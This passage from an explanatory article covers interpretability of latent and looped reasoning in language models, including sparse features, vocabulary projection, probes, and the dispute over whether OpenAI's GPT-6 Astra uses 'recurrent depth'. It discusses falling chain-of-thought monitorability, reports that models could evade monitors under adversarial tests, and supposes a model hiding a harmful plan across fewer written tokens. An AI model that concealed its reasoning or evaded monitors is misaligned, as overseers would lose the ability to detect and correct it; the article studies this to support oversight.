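The model, based on Llama-3.2-1B, solved 40.2% of arithmetic problems, about the same as a similar model without the dictionary (40.1%) but fewer than one that reasoned in text (49.4%). Its most active features affect the answer. Removing the top ten at every step lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points, while removing ten active features chosen at random lowered it by 0.7 points.

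The sparse features may contribute less than this suggests, though. In a separate test, switching off the whole sparse part lowered accuracy by only 5 points, less than removing its ten strongest features did. One possible explanation is that, without the strongest features, the remaining ones produce an unusual vector that does more harm than having no features. Removing the linear part reduced accuracy to 0.3%, so much of what the model carries from step to step lies outside the dictionary.

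The features also still need names. Wang and colleagues labelled some by finding the nearest tokens, but they call this a weak test of meaning and leave a systematic account to future work. Their design can isolate features that affect the reasoning, including those for unfamiliar concepts, but it doesn't show what those features mean.

### Human steps in, human steps out

All of these methods rely on written solutions in training. Coconut replaces written steps with vectors, and CODI learns to match a model that writes out its steps. Wang and colleagues go further and use sums of the token vectors from written reasoning as training targets, so their model learns latent steps built from word vectors. Researchers can find familiar steps in models trained this way, which is unsurprising given the training.

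Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their encouraging results may be an artefact of this training. They warn that vocabulary projection may fail on models with weaker ties to natural language, such as those that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. Aswal and colleagues cite work in which the vectors became more alike and drifted away from the token vectors as researchers added latent steps, which would make the words nearest to those vectors less informative.

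If training rewarded only correct answers, the reward would not favour steps that match a written solution. Even on Carmen's problem, a model could replace 3 crosswords with 6 sudokus, which take the same time, and compute 5 × (6 + 8) = 70. A researcher looking for 30 and 40 would find 6 and 14 instead, and might conclude that the vectors were meaningless. A person can work out this alternative, but on a harder problem the intermediate quantity might be one that nobody has thought of, like some of AlphaZero's plans.

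Dilgren and Wiegreffe's study is also limited by its small models, which have at most about a billion parameters, and by its use of simple arithmetic, which leaves few sensible routes to the answer. Looped models need separate study because their hidden steps are repeated passes through the same layers. *Inside the Loop* (2026) examines how looped transformers carry out permutation traversal, an artificial task far less varied than the work of a commercial model.

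### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Looping became a public issue in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used it in GPT-6 Astra. According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the report relied on an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development", who said the model used "recurrent depth", another name for looping. "Neuralese" is an informal term for reasoning in vectors that people can't read.

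Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He argued that Astra can't do much more computation between tokens than earlier models could, so it still has to write down much of its reasoning. Hashim points out that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence.

Suppose that working out a harmful plan takes 1,000 consecutive layers of processing. A model with a depth of 100 needs ten passes, so it has to write at least nine tokens along the way. A model with a depth of 200 needs five passes and at least four tokens. Doubling the depth roughly halves the number of points at which a person could notice the plan, whether the extra depth comes from loops or new layers. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar comparison and concludes that, on Pachocki's argument, a model with a modest loop is no more worrying than an ordinary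 model of the same depth.

The argument from layer counts is a good reply to the claim that Astra reasons entirely in vectors, but outsiders can't check it. Astral Codex Ten's figures of 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra are guesses. Depth also limits only how long a model can compute before it writes something, so what it writes may still be uninformative.

Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that several critics worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Pachocki's figure describes one model and sets no limit for later ones, so it doesn't address this concern. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

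OpenAI's own tests found a "substantial decrease" in Astra's monitorability compared with earlier models, according to the system card quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. The Stack quotes a further finding that monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths. *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces a passage that defines monitorability in these tests as how much incriminating information about misbehaviour the chain of thought contains.

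In its safety overview, OpenAI says that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where they were told to try. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

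These findings don't show that looping caused the decline. According to Kahn, Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He may be right, since a more capable model can presumably do more in a single pass however its layers are arranged. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol can't separate the effect of looping from that of greater capability, because the models probably differ in many other ways. A better test would train two models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and compare how much each writes about its reasoning on equally hard problems.

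### What changes for probes and sparse autoencoders

Probes and sparse autoencoders both work on activations, which a looped transformer still produces at every layer. It also has a token at every position, so researchers can collect the passages that activate a feature in the usual way. Both tools have already been used on reasoning that a model doesn't write down, such as the intermediate sum of 14 when a model added 6 and 8 to find the month six months after August.

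The main complication is that a repeated layer produces several activations for one token. In the four-layer example, the second layer runs three times. For the question about three spiders and two dogs, a direction for "the current result" might hold 24 on the first pass and 32 on the last. A probe for the number of spider legs could work on the first pass and fail on the last, even though the direction still represents "the current result". Researchers would need to test each pass separately before concluding that the information is missing.

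The repeated layers have the same weights on every pass, so they can only use a concept in a form that those weights can process. Some directions may therefore keep their meaning from one pass to the next, and one dictionary might then work for all the passes. Researchers could test this by training an SAE on one pass and measuring how well it reconstructs activations from the others. Replacing activations with reconstructions would be riskier than in an ordinary model, though, because the same layers would process any error again on the next pass.

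Models that feed vectors back are harder to interpret, because a latent step has no token. Automatic labelling would have only the question, the answer and perhaps a list of nearest words to work from. A natural language autoencoder could describe the vector, but that step would have no text to check the description against.

Researchers would also lose their usual source of labels for training probes. Chang and colleagues needed written steps to train their linear map, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe needed known solutions for their first search. If a model learned its latent steps from reward alone, researchers might know the right answer to every problem but not the steps the model takes to reach it. Even without labels, they could change a vector and measure the effect on the answer. This would help them find the vectors that matter, but they would still have to work out what those vectors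 represent.
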